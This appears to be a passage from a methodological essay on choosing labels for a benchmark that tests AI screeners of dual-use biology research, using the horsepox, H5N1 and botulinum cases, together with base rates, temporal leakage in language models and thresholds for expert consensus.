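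Some publishers have rules that allow them to reject a paper because of its risk. Under its policy *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Springer declines a paper when the risk of misuse outweighs any potential benefit. But a general policy cannot show why editors rejected the horsepox manuscript.

The rejections can still support the more modest label "needs extra review." At least one editor saw a biosecurity problem, and *PLOS ONE* sent the paper to a special committee. A screener that applies this label is therefore flagging a concern that came up at two or more journals, whatever it recommends about publication.

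### The PLOS ONE committee

PLOS, the publisher of *PLOS ONE*, has a dual-use research committee of its editors and outside experts. Its chair was Grant McFadden, a poxvirus specialist at Arizona State University who also sat on WHO's smallpox committee and told NPR that he knew Evans well. He and about six other members discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks. They did not consult outside security experts because they thought they had enough expertise themselves.

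PLOS asked the committee to consider whether the study offered new information that could be misused to make smallpox virus. In a statement that Koblentz reproduces, PLOS reported that the committee found no new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus", since the authors had used methods already known from work on other viruses. The committee "unanimously agreed" that the benefits of publication, especially for vaccine development, outweighed the risks. But McFadden told NPR that "everyone who weighed in" was convinced, so the decision may have been unanimous only among the members who replied.

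When several outsiders learned that publication was near, they wrote to the journal to try to stop it. They included Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and David Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in 2012. One of them asked whether the journal could withhold some details to allow time for wider discussion. Ron Atlas, a member of the committee, saw the letters only a few days before publication and said they would not have changed his mind. PLOS has not published the deliberations, so it is unclear whether the committee considered redaction, and the options field in this case record must stay partly blank.

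The committee may also have lacked a relevant fact. The authors wrote in the published paper that the only known specimen of natural horsepox was "unavailable for investigation". A month later, NPR reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a sample, and that Evans had traced it in 2014 and could have obtained it for research. He told NPR he had not pursued it because old restrictions on the sample might have prevented Tonix from selling a vaccine. Seth Lederman, who runs Tonix, said he would not have wanted to synthesize the virus if he had known about the sample.

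This discovery weakens the case for doing the experiment more than the case for publishing it. The synthetic virus already existed when the paper reached *PLOS ONE*, but a funder who learned about the sample in 2014 could have asked why anyone needed a synthetic virus. A screener could therefore consistently recommend against funding the proposal and in favor of publishing the finished paper.

### How much the vaccine was worth

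The committee put most weight on vaccine development, which also drew the critics' most detailed objections. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, argues that the promised benefit requires four assumptions to be true: that the virus in modern smallpox vaccines descends directly from horsepox, that horsepox would make a safer vaccine, that existing vaccines are not safe enough, and that there is demand for a new one.

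He doubts all four. The team copied a strain from a 1976 outbreak among Mongolian horses, which he thinks is more likely a cousin of the vaccine virus than its ancestor. He finds nothing in its genes to suggest it would be milder. The newest vaccines already avoid the heart inflammation that derailed a US vaccination campaign in 2002–2003. The US government, the only customer large enough to make a new vaccine profitable, had said it would rather improve the vaccines it has.

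DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, mainly answer the last two points. Stockpiled vaccines expire, and the government may replace them with something different, so a past purchase does not rule out future interest. A vaccine that some people cannot safely take also brings added costs, such as the treatments the government stores for its side effects. They also list other possible uses for the synthetic virus, including cancer treatment and vaccines against other diseases. Noyce and Evans likewise point to possible uses against cancer and malaria, and say there is "no short or simple answer" to whether the world needs another smallpox vaccine.

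Koblentz seems to have the stronger argument about the vaccine, because he gives specific reasons to think a benefit is unlikely, while his opponents mostly show that one is possible. Evans was unsure, and told NPR that he could argue either side depending on the day of the week. The wider benefits for research are harder to dismiss, and Koblentz accepts that the work may have some value for studying virus genomes and developing cancer treatments. A screener should therefore get credit for doubting the vaccine's benefit even if it recommends publishing.

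### How much the paper would help someone make smallpox

Experts disagreed about whether the paper contained anything new. In CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, Evans said that everything his team had described was already well known in the field. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, sees no major change in the likelihood that smallpox will return, though he was the academic editor who handled the paper for *PLOS ONE*. Before the paper appeared, the virologist Paul Duprex said in CIDRAP's *Canadian group creates poxvirus, prompting dual-use discussion* that the result "shouldn't surprise anyone". Endy disagreed, and told NPR that the paper included things he wouldn't know how to do and that nobody had done before.

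Koblentz objects in particular to the committee's word "specifically". He argues that a paper about horsepox can help someone make smallpox without mentioning it, because the methods carry over. Evans himself had told WHO that his work was a "stark demonstration" that others could do the same with smallpox virus. Inglesby argues that even if the advance was small, it was unwise to put the full instructions in one paper. He also rejects the argument that the experiment was worth doing to prove it was possible, because that reasoning would justify creating almost any new danger to show that it exists.

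Other biosecurity specialists focused on how hard the work would be to repeat. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017) concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such experiments would remain technically challenging even after publication, which limits who could misuse them. Berger and colleagues note that the team's figures of six months and $100,000 leave out years of earlier work and the skills the laboratory already had. Noyce and Evans agree that the work takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. DiEuliis and Gronvall caution that an approach that worked for horsepox might not work for smallpox without further research.

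The two camps are closer than they sound on who could misuse the paper. DiEuliis and Gronvall accept that it could help experienced people who intended harm, and Inglesby means the same people when he writes of a scientific group "determined to synthesize smallpox". Neither argument requires that an amateur could follow the paper. They differ more over how much a small added chance of smallpox should count. DiEuliis and Gronvall expect doctors to recognize an outbreak quickly, and note that the United States has enough vaccine for most of its population. Inglesby answers that almost nobody is immune today, and that a few countries hold most of the world's limited vaccine.

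Both sides therefore accept the relevance of a screener's finding that the work is difficult to repeat, but that finding doesn't settle whether to publish. The answer also depends on the decision rule, as it did for H5N1. Koblentz told ContagionLive's *Synthesizing Biological Threats* that the risks from horsepox were "farther over the horizon" than those from an H5N1 virus that can spread between mammals. By that description, horsepox would hardly meet NSABB's condition of a significant near-term risk. His case against publishing would have to rest on the board's other condition, a risk too great for any benefit to justify, and he did call the research "all risk and no reward".

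In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) uses the horsepox case to show how published methods and the media coverage that follows can spread harmful knowledge. He argues that the case supports better screening of DNA orders "whether or not the benefits justified the risks". Because he gives no verdict on publication, a test builder should not count him as a vote against the paper.

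### Whether US rules applied

The US dual-use rules did not cover the horsepox synthesis. NTI's *Risky Business*, a statement from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that the rules did not cover privately funded research or research abroad. It adds that they would probably not have applied even to a federally funded American laboratory, because horsepox was not a listed agent.

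Berger and colleagues checked that last claim policy by policy, imagining the same experiment in the United States.

| US rule in force at the time | Would it have covered the experiment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 | No | Smallpox virus was on the list of fifteen agents, but horsepox virus was not |
| Controls on possessing dangerous agents | No | Horsepox virus was not on that list either |
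| 2017 guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Probably not | The virus is not known to infect people, and the guidance exempted vaccine development |
| Federal ban on making smallpox virus | Probably not | The Justice Department read the ban as covering viruses made from smallpox virus |
| NIH biosafety guidelines | Yes, at institutions with federal funding | They covered work with synthetic genetic material |

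Under the last row, a local biosafety committee would have reviewed the experiment, but mainly to protect laboratory workers and the public from accidents. Inglesby worried about what readers could learn from the paper, which the committee would have considered only if its institution went beyond the federal rules.

For a test, "not covered by the 2014 policy" is a correct label, while "DURC: no" would be misleading because no US reviewer examined the study. Noyce and Evans themselves describe it as DURC because any method for assembling horsepox virus could be used to make smallpox virus. The study could also be classified differently under today's policy, since re-creating an extinct agent is one of the seven outcomes it lists.

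### Labels the record can support

The H5N1 record includes a vote count and reasons from both the majority and the minority of a government advisory board. The horsepox record includes a one-paragraph statement from a publisher, but no public ruling from a government board. Arturo Casadevall, who served on NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, told NPR that journal editors cannot judge how far others might misuse a paper, and called for a national board to advise them.

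Koblentz and the PLOS committee both weighed the benefits of publishing the horsepox paper against its risks and reached opposite conclusions. The case is therefore contested, although the two sides may not have had the same information and never voted together.

| Question | Label | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Did the 2014 US policy require a review? | No | Says nothing about how dangerous the study was |
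| Is it DURC in the general sense? | Yes | Rests mainly on the authors' own description and their critics' agreement |
| Should a journal send it for dual-use review? | Yes | *PLOS ONE* did, and at least one other journal raised the issue |
| Should *PLOS ONE* publish it? | Publish, according to its committee | Contested by outside experts |
| Should the journal have redacted it? | None | One letter raised the idea, and no answer is public |
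| What share of experts favored publication? | None | Nobody polled them |

An entry of "one journal of three", or 33%, would be misleading in the last row because the two rejections may have been about novelty or workload rather than dual-use risk. The three journals also may not have seen the same text, since Noyce and Evans say that comments from the Canadian agencies guided their final version.

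Even if all three had judged the same text on risk alone, the fraction would be misleading, because authors stop submitting once a journal accepts. Suppose 20% of suitable journals would accept a paper, and each decides independently. The chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, after three journals and about 89% after ten, so persistent authors will probably get the paper published. If they always continue until a journal accepts, the share of acceptances among the journals they tried will average about 40%, twice the true figure.

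Inglesby makes the same point without the arithmetic, writing that a paper needs only one willing journal to be published. Philosophers call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take a controversial step on their own, somebody is more likely to take it. *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to dual-use research.

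Counting published opinions would not give a vote share either. *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus* (Imperiale, 2018) introduced a critical article by Koblentz and a more favorable one by DiEuliis and Gronvall as a deliberate pair. *Horsepox* (Coyne, 2018) presented the essays by Inglesby, Esvelt, Thiel, and Noyce and Evans as four "balanced and differing perspectives". The editors chose these writers because they disagreed, so the even split between them does not show how experts in general were divided.

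## Using the final decision or later events as the label

The final decision on a study is the easiest label to find. It is suitable for testing whether a screener can predict what institutions will do, but not for testing how well a screener judges risk, because nearly every decision on record was to publish. For most of the famous studies, later events don't show who was right either.

### Why final decisions are attractive

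A final decision usually has a date and somebody's name attached, so anyone can check the label without trusting the test builder. For the H5N1 papers, Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* quotes Francis Collins as writing that he and the health secretary had told the journals their decision.

Unlike advisers, the people who make final decisions have to deal with the consequences. NSABB's members, for example, could recommend redaction in 2011 without having to make it work. Officials may also have evidence that outsiders will never see, such as the classified briefing on H5N1. A panel that a test builder convenes years later would lack that evidence.

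### A screener that always answers "publish"

Using the final decisions as labels is difficult because they hardly vary. The table shows the two publishers' counts from Rappert beside his figures for a funder, the Wellcome Trust.

| Source | Submissions | Flagged for dual-use concerns | Refused for that reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after the 2003 guidelines | 16,000 (a sample) | 3 | Not given |
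| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008, biology | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, to the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 | 0 (both failed on scientific merit) |

A program that answers "no security objection" to every manuscript, without reading any of them, would match all 74,000 decisions at the Nature Publishing Group. A screener that picks out exactly the 28 manuscripts the editors flagged, but advises rejecting them, would score lower, matching 73,972 of the 74,000 decisions (99.96%).

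Using "needs extra review" as the label doesn't solve this. Always answering "no review" would be 99.96% accurate at the Nature Publishing Group and 99.98% accurate at the microbiology journals. A screener that caught all 28 manuscripts flagged at the Nature Publishing Group and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 740 false alarms. Fewer than 4% of its flags would be right, and its accuracy would be 99.0%, again lower than always answering "no review". But an editor who badly wanted to catch those 28 papers might gladly check 768 manuscripts instead of 74,000. A test should therefore report the accuracy of always answering "no review" beside the screener's, and count missed papers and false alarms separately.

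The pattern goes beyond these publishers. Rappert, writing in 2014, found no formal civilian review since 2003 that had concluded the risks outweighed the benefits. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* finds that reviewers ultimately favored publication in each of the best-known disputes, which concerned 1918 influenza, two kinds of bird flu and horsepox.

Many other papers appeared without anyone considering misuse. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey that 155 life-science journals answered. Only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use".

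Decisions to hold back can also come too early to leave a record. Rappert cites a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in which nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research in some way because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of the people contacted completed the survey, so the true share may be much lower. Still, a test built on journal decisions will miss this restraint, because journals never receive the experiments that scientists drop or the results they leave out.

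### Four lesser-known cases

The older famous cases add little variety.

| Study | What happened | Who weighed the risk of misuse first | Label for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified mousepox virus, 2001 | The paper appeared in the *Journal of Virology* | Journals had not yet agreed on a procedure | None |
| Synthesis of poliovirus, 2002 | The paper appeared in *Science* | Journals had not yet agreed on a procedure | None |
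| 1918 influenza virus, 2005 | Papers on its genome and its reconstruction appeared | The journals, which judged the benefits greater | Publish |
| New botulinum toxin, 2013 | The papers appeared without the toxin's genetic sequence | The authors, federal agencies and the journal | Redact |

The first two rows have no label because "published" shows only that nobody stopped the paper. Harris writes in *Dual-Use Threats* that the mousepox study might have interested few people outside the field if the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters had not followed seven months later. Rappert reports that the Australian scientists who did the study pointed to earlier studies, and later ones of their own, that also indicated how to make viruses deadlier. Those studies drew little attention. A study's place on the famous list therefore depends partly on when it came out.

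A test builder who ignored these gaps and counted all four, together with the two H5N1 papers and the horsepox paper, would have seven final decisions. Always answering "publish in full", without reading any of the papers, would match six of them, or 86%. A screener that recommended redacting the botulinum papers and Fouchier's H5N1 paper would get the same score, even though it identified the only restriction in the set and its only mismatch was caution about a paper that split NSABB 12 to 6.

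### Law, options and earlier circulation

Even a decision that somebody made carefully may have turned on something other than risk and benefit.

The law is one such factor. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) explain in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that, under a 1985 US directive, the results of fundamental research could only be published openly or classified. Classifying the H5N1 papers was impractical because the scientists had done the work in an unclassified setting. Export controls were a possible third option, but they do not restrict what US citizens tell one another inside the country, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*. Constitutional protection of free speech also strongly limits what the government can suppress when it has not funded the research. Government money now accounts for less than half of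 life-science funding, according to *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*.

These limits apply to governments, but a journal can still redact a paper if the authors agree, as happened with the botulinum toxin paper. So when an official approves publication, the label may mean "the risk is acceptable" or "we have no workable way to stop this", and readers can tell which only from the written reasons.

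The answer options also affect how much a "publish" label leaves out. Imperiale and Casadevall write that editors facing such papers have "almost always opted for full publication", but usually asked the authors for more detail on safety and security, and often ran an editorial explaining the scientific value. A screener that recommends publication with those conditions is more accurate than one that only says "publish", but a test with two possible answers would score them equally.

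Finally, the information in a paper may already be public when an editor decides whether to publish it, because scientists present results at conferences and post preprints, which are papers put online before journal review. Once a preprint has described a dangerous method, rejecting the article does little to keep the method from anyone who wants it. An editor could therefore reasonably publish a paper that should never have become public, while a screener that sees only the text could reasonably advise against it. The case record should state what had circulated by the date of the decision.

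### Fifteen years without known misuse

There is no public evidence that anyone has used one of these papers to cause harm. The National Academies counted one serious biosecurity incident in the United States up to 2017, the anthrax letters of 2001, but warned that the data on incidents were incomplete. The lack of known harm doesn't establish that the journals were right to publish.

However, a period without misuse is weak evidence about the risk when misuse is rare. If the chance of misuse is *p* each year, independent of other years, the chance of no misuse in 15 years is (1 − *p*)¹⁵.

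| Chance of misuse each year | Chance of 15 years without misuse |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 86% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 18% | 5% |

Fifteen years without misuse are good evidence only against a yearly chance of roughly 18% or more, and nobody's position in the H5N1 dispute required a risk that high. Those years barely help distinguish a yearly chance of 0.1% from one of 1%. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should now consider the lower one about 53% likely. If misuse would kill a million people, those figures mean 1,000 and 10,000 expected deaths a year.

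Combining cases provides limited help. If seven studies each carried an independent 1% yearly risk of misuse for 15 years, there would still be a 35% chance of seeing no misuse. The yearly risk may also be rising because, as Imperiale and Casadevall observe, the necessary technologies are becoming available to more people and countries. A secret state weapons program could also have used a paper without outsiders finding out.

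The label "no known harm" also has the same defect as "published". Both apply to every case, so a screener can score 100% by never objecting.

### Benefits that are hard to trace

Later events might instead show whether the promised benefits arrived. Collins wrote that the H5N1 findings had "clear value", while NSABB was divided over how soon they would help surveillance. Imperiale and Casadevall, who both sat on the board, report that supporters of such experiments consider the data useful for surveillance and that opponents think the inherent risk makes the work morally unjustifiable. Both views could be right, and Imperiale and Casadevall add that nobody can measure the value of research in real time. In 2018 they still saw no consensus on whether the value of some experiments justified the risk.

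To show that these papers had a benefit, a test builder would need to find something that health officials would not have done without them, such as choosing a different strain for a vaccine. Even that would not show that the benefit was worth the risk, or that officials needed the full text to get it.

The later history of the horsepox-based vaccine is no easier to use as a label. Vaccines can take more than a decade to develop, and companies abandon some for commercial reasons, so the lack of a license would be weak evidence that the *PLOS ONE* committee overrated the benefit. The 2022 mpox outbreak created a new need for smallpox-type vaccines, which supports those who said that demand could return, but governments mainly used an existing vaccine, which supports Koblentz's doubt that a new one was necessary.

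In *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, Koblentz (2020) reports that Tonix, the company that paid for the horsepox work, announced in January 2020 that it had also synthesized vaccinia, another relative of the smallpox virus. This later event fits his earlier argument that the methods carry over from one virus in the family to another. It is much weaker evidence that strangers could learn the methods from the horsepox paper, because Tonix already had access to the expertise.

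### The botulinum toxin: a label that changed twice

The botulinum case is the best candidate for a label based on later events, because the authors gave a specific reason for withholding the sequence, one that other scientists could test.

In 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Existing antitoxins did not appear to work against it. After the researchers consulted several federal agencies, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let them leave out the genetic sequence until a treatment was available.

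The reason then seemed to disappear. Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reports that scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) finally received the strain and found that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile protected mice. CIDRAP reports a possible explanation from Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study. The California team had used an older military antitoxin that may have been less potent, though she called this "just my guess".

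Later work partly restored the concern. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019) concluded in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* that the stockpiled antitoxin is far less potent against this toxin than against the ordinary type, and that one vial might not be enough for some patients. Two of the paper's authors had also worked on the original discovery, so they had some stake in how dangerous the toxin looked.

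A test builder who took the label from later events would have marked the same 2013 decision to redact as unnecessary in 2015 and as at least partly justified after 2019.

The release of the sequence needs a separate version of the case. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published it in December 2014, before any scientific paper had shown that existing antitoxins worked. According to CIDRAP, they had consulted the CDC and knew of its preliminary results. Judged from the published literature alone, their decision looks reckless. "Redact" in 2013 and "publish" in 2014 can both be correct, since the people deciding had different information.

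### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

Labels based on later events don't separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. A sound decision can turn out badly, and someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still made a bad decision.

Psychologists have found two related errors in how people judge past decisions. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who learned how a historical episode ended rated that ending as more likely than people who did not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the decision itself by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rated the same medical decision as better reasoned when the patient did well, although they knew everything the doctor had known about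 the odds.

A test builder who assigns labels today knows that an antitoxin worked, and may feel that the California team should have expected it (hindsight bias) or mark down the team's caution because the danger shrank (outcome bias). The fair standard is what the team knew in 2013 or could have found out with reasonable effort.

By that standard, withholding the sequence looks defensible, but the handling of the strain is open to criticism. In a commentary summarized by CIDRAP, Paul Keim, who had chaired NSABB during the H5N1 reviews, praised the researchers for recognizing the danger and the journal for redacting the details while still publishing the warning. But he thought other laboratories could have received the strain sooner, perhaps even before publication, and could have been given the sequence in confidence. Other botulism researchers had complained that they could neither confirm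 the claim nor look for ways to protect the public. Keim's criticism doesn't depend on the results of the antitoxin tests, because earlier sharing would have been even more valuable if the antitoxins had failed.

A screener that recommended "redact the sequence, but share it and the strain with vetted laboratories now" would have improved on the actual decision. If the label is "redact", the screener gets no credit for recommending sharing, and if the label is based on the 2015 result, its whole answer counts as wrong.

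### When the screener knows the ending

A language model given the revised Fouchier paper can answer "publish" just because its training data included reports that *Science* published it. This is especially likely when the label is the final decision, because almost every account of a case repeats that decision.

Researchers who study forecasting have examined the same problem, which they call temporal leakage. They test models on past events as if those events had not yet happened, and worry that the models already know the results. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that even a partial memory can greatly inflate a score. They treat the model's answer as a blend:

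*P* = (1 − *w*) × *H* + *w* × *Y*

Here *H* is the probability the model would give without leaked knowledge, *Y* is the real outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and *w* is the fraction of the distance from *H* to *Y* that memory moves the answer. Suppose a screener without leaked knowledge would give the revised Fouchier paper a 60% chance of publication, and *w* is 0.5. The paper was published, so the screener's answer rises to 80%. The squared error, a standard penalty for such forecasts, falls by three quarters, from 0.16 to 0.04. In general, memory removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error, so even a *w* of 0.3 removes 51%.

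Under this model, leakage inflates scores most when the outcome surprised people and the training data covered it heavily. The H5N1 papers meet both conditions, given their apparent reversal and years of press coverage.

Zhang and Stadie's measurements are more reassuring than their theory. Among the leading models they tested, they found one sign of leakage at a training cutoff, the date when a model's training data end. They found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs of five other models whose scores had looked suspicious. However, they caution that a small effect at the cutoff does not rule out more leakage elsewhere. Little text about an event exists just after it happens, whereas articles about H5N1 have been accumulating since 2011.

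It is also hard to measure how much a screener has memorized. The usual check compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie ran this check on five models, using only questions whose answers came after each model's cutoff, so none of them could have memorized an answer. The check still flagged four of the five for leakage, because a model's training data is legitimately more informative about events close to its cutoff. Their own methods need either cases on both sides of a known cutoff or a comparable model that was not trained on the outcomes. Neither is available for the famous dual-use cases, which ended between 2001 and 2018, before the cutoff of any current model. A language model old enough to predate the outcomes would be too weak to compare.

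Simple precautions don't work well either. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later knowledge fails, because models cannot reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent. According to Zhang and Stadie, rewording a case can reveal partial but not complete memorization, since a model that fully remembers the outcome gives the same answer however the question is worded. A screener with a search tool may also find the outcome online. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that search engines return later information even when the user restricts the dates.

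Paleka and colleagues also describe a kind of leak that doesn't depend on memory. Suppose a test in 2025 includes a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" A forecaster who knows the date of the test can rule out "yes", because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026 and nobody could have graded that answer yet. They found a similar flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset. Nearly every case in a test built from published papers has this flaw, because the test builder has the text only because somebody published it. A screener that realizes it is reading an old case can therefore infer the final decision without evaluating the research.

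New manuscripts avoid most of this problem if their reviewers decide after the model's release date, which Paleka and colleagues treat as a firm limit on what the model can have learned in training. But flagged manuscripts are too rare to collect quickly. For the famous cases, a test builder can at least change a fact that ought to matter, such as whether a countermeasure has failed, and see whether the screener's answer changes. If the screener still gives the historical answer, it may be relying on a memorized result.

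## Using only cases on which experts agreed

A test builder who distrusts final decisions and later events can base labels on reviewers' judgments. The builder can ask several reviewers the same question and use the majority's answer, or set a consensus threshold and drop every case that falls short of it. The threshold gives more dependable labels, but it removes the contested cases, which were the reason for testing a screener on famous studies.

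Medical researchers use both majority labels and unanimous cases to evaluate new diagnostic tests when no existing test can establish what was wrong with each patient. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, three physicians judged each patient's file separately, and the label was the answer given by at least two of them. *A host-protein signature is superior to other biomarkers*, which is also about a blood test for infections, kept only the patients on whom all three physicians agreed.

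### One vote under several rules

NSABB's 12–6 vote on Fouchier's revised paper gets a label under some common rules and drops out under others.

| Rule | Votes needed out of 18 | Does 12–6 give a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 10 | Yes |
| At least two-thirds | 12 | Yes |
| At least 70% | 13 | No |
| At least 75% | 14 | No |
| At least 80% | 15 | No |
| Unanimity | 18 | No |

The vote exactly meets the two-thirds rule, so a builder who writes "more than two-thirds", or rounds the threshold up to 67%, excludes the case. The result also depends on whether the builder counts absent members. The board had 22 voting members in autumn 2011, and if it still had 22 in March, the twelve in the majority were only 55% of them.

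How the builder groups the answers can also create or remove a consensus. NSABB's first advice on the H5N1 papers was unanimous if the label is "do not publish in full", but not if it is "redact". *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) describes an experiment that compared rating scales of three, five and nine points, each with a 75% threshold. The five-point scale produced the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most, but the scales also differed in how many points counted as agreement.

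### What a threshold buys and what it costs

A high agreement threshold mainly makes labels more repeatable. Suppose two-thirds of all qualified experts favor publishing a paper, and a new panel of 18 is drawn from them at random. The chance that most of the new panel favors publication is about 89%. That chance rises above 99.9% if 90% of experts favor publication and falls to about 58% if 55% do. When a screener contradicts a label that nearly all reviewers supported, the builder can therefore be fairly sure that a different panel would have chosen the same label.

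The threshold will let some contested cases through by chance. If experts favor publication two to one, a panel of 18 will still reach 75% for publication about 23% of the time. These figures assume that reviewers judge independently and that both panels come from the same pool of experts.

The drawback is clear in the board's two H5N1 votes of March 2012. A 75% agreement threshold keeps the unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper and drops the one on Fouchier's. The only label left is "publish in full", which a program that always answers "publish" would get right.

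### How dropping uncertain cases raises the score

A study in diagnostic medicine shows how much this kind of selection can raise a score. In *A 29-mRNA host response test from blood*, Safarika, Wacker and colleagues (2021) evaluated a test meant to tell bacterial from viral infections. Three infectious disease physicians reviewed the records of 397 emergency patients in Greece and classified each infection as present, probable, unlikely or absent. They reached consensus on only about a quarter of the patients. The researchers calculated the test's accuracy for that quarter, then for all patients, with each uncertain case forced into "yes" or "no".

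Liesenfeld, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in *Clinical validation of an AI-based blood testing device for diagnosis and prognosis*, using a larger trial of a later test from the same company, Inflammatix. The company employed some of the researchers on both papers. Kaplan, Klein and colleagues (2021) reported a smaller study of 162 children with fever in *A Rapid Host-Protein Signature Based on TNF-related Apoptosis-Induced Ligand (TRAIL)*. They first made the experts choose between bacterial and viral for every child, then allowed them to answer "indeterminate" and removed those cases.

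All three groups measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen infected patient higher than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Study and infection | Patients with consensus labels | AUC on those patients | AUC on all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safarika and colleagues, bacterial | 102 of 397 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
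| Safarika and colleagues, viral | 102 of 397 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Liesenfeld and colleagues, bacterial | 729 of 1,222 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Liesenfeld and colleagues, viral | 729 of 1,222 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, bacterial or viral | Not given | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The difference in the last row could easily be chance, because the margins of error overlap widely. The other drops are larger, and in the Greek study the choice of patients also changed which test looked best. On the consensus cases, the new test scored 0.94 and procalcitonin, an existing blood marker for bacterial infection, scored 0.88. On all patients, the two were nearly level, at 0.76 and 0.77. However, the physicians had seen the procalcitonin results when they labeled the cases, which may have raised that marker's scores.

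There are two explanations for the lower scores on all patients. In *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) warn that excluding indeterminate patients leaves only those who clearly do or do not have the disease, so the study may overestimate the test's accuracy. Safarika and colleagues instead blame unreliable labels, and call the consensus figure the "fairest" because a forced label may be wrong, which would make a correct test result count as an error. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the two scores alone cannot show how much each contributes.

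Safarika and colleagues' consensus group also had a different mix of patients. It included only one patient without an infection, so it provided almost no evidence of how the test performs on people who are ill for another reason. Likewise, a builder who drops contested studies should check which types of research this removes.

A related problem arises when the test itself gives no clear answer, as when a screener replies "cannot tell". *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* reports that heart scans were 87% accurate when the 78 of 285 blood vessels they did not show clearly enough were excluded, and 66% accurate when those vessels were included. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends keeping such results, showing them separately and counting them as errors when calculating accuracy. Counting them as errors may be too harsh, since *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic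 studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* treated unclear scans as missing data in a statistical model and got estimates close to those from excluding them. For a screener, the best course is to report how often it declined to answer, along with its accuracy on the rest.

The medical figures cannot predict how much a screener's score would rise. A patient either has a bacterial infection or does not, even if no physician can tell. Reviewers of a dual-use paper sometimes disagree about a fact, such as how lethal Fouchier's virus was, but they also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. That second question may have no correct answer, so a forced label on it cannot be treated as a noisy measurement of one.

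### How membership makes a consensus

A threshold measures agreement within one group, and another group can agree just as strongly on the opposite answer. At the WHO consultation on H5N1, attended largely by influenza researchers and health officials, 20 of the 22 participants (91%) apparently supported eventual full publication. NSABB, a mix of scientists and security specialists, had unanimously opposed full publication of the same manuscripts. Even a threshold of 85% would therefore accept contradictory labels for the same manuscripts. If all 22 voting members of NSABB took part in its decision, pooling the two groups would give a nearly even split. The groups differed in their instructions and information as well as their membership.

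The horsepox paper passes the agreement filter even more easily, because a builder who relied on the *PLOS ONE* committee's unanimous judgment would count it as a clear case despite the outside experts' objections.

A mixed panel can hide the same problem. Suppose all the virologists on a panel of 20 favor publication and all the security specialists oppose it. A panel of 15 virologists and 5 security specialists would reach a 75% consensus to publish, while reversing the numbers would produce a 75% consensus against. The result depends on how many of each profession were invited, and the builder can detect this only by reporting the votes by profession.

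Schifano and Niederberger report that panels drawn from several fields generally reach consensus on fewer questions than panels from a single field. A builder who wants many usable cases therefore has an incentive to recruit experts from fewer fields. The resulting labels would look firmer but represent fewer points of view.

### Delphi studies and manufactured agreement

Researchers who want a consensus often use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the late 1940s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Anonymity should make it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the summaries let people reconsider their answers.

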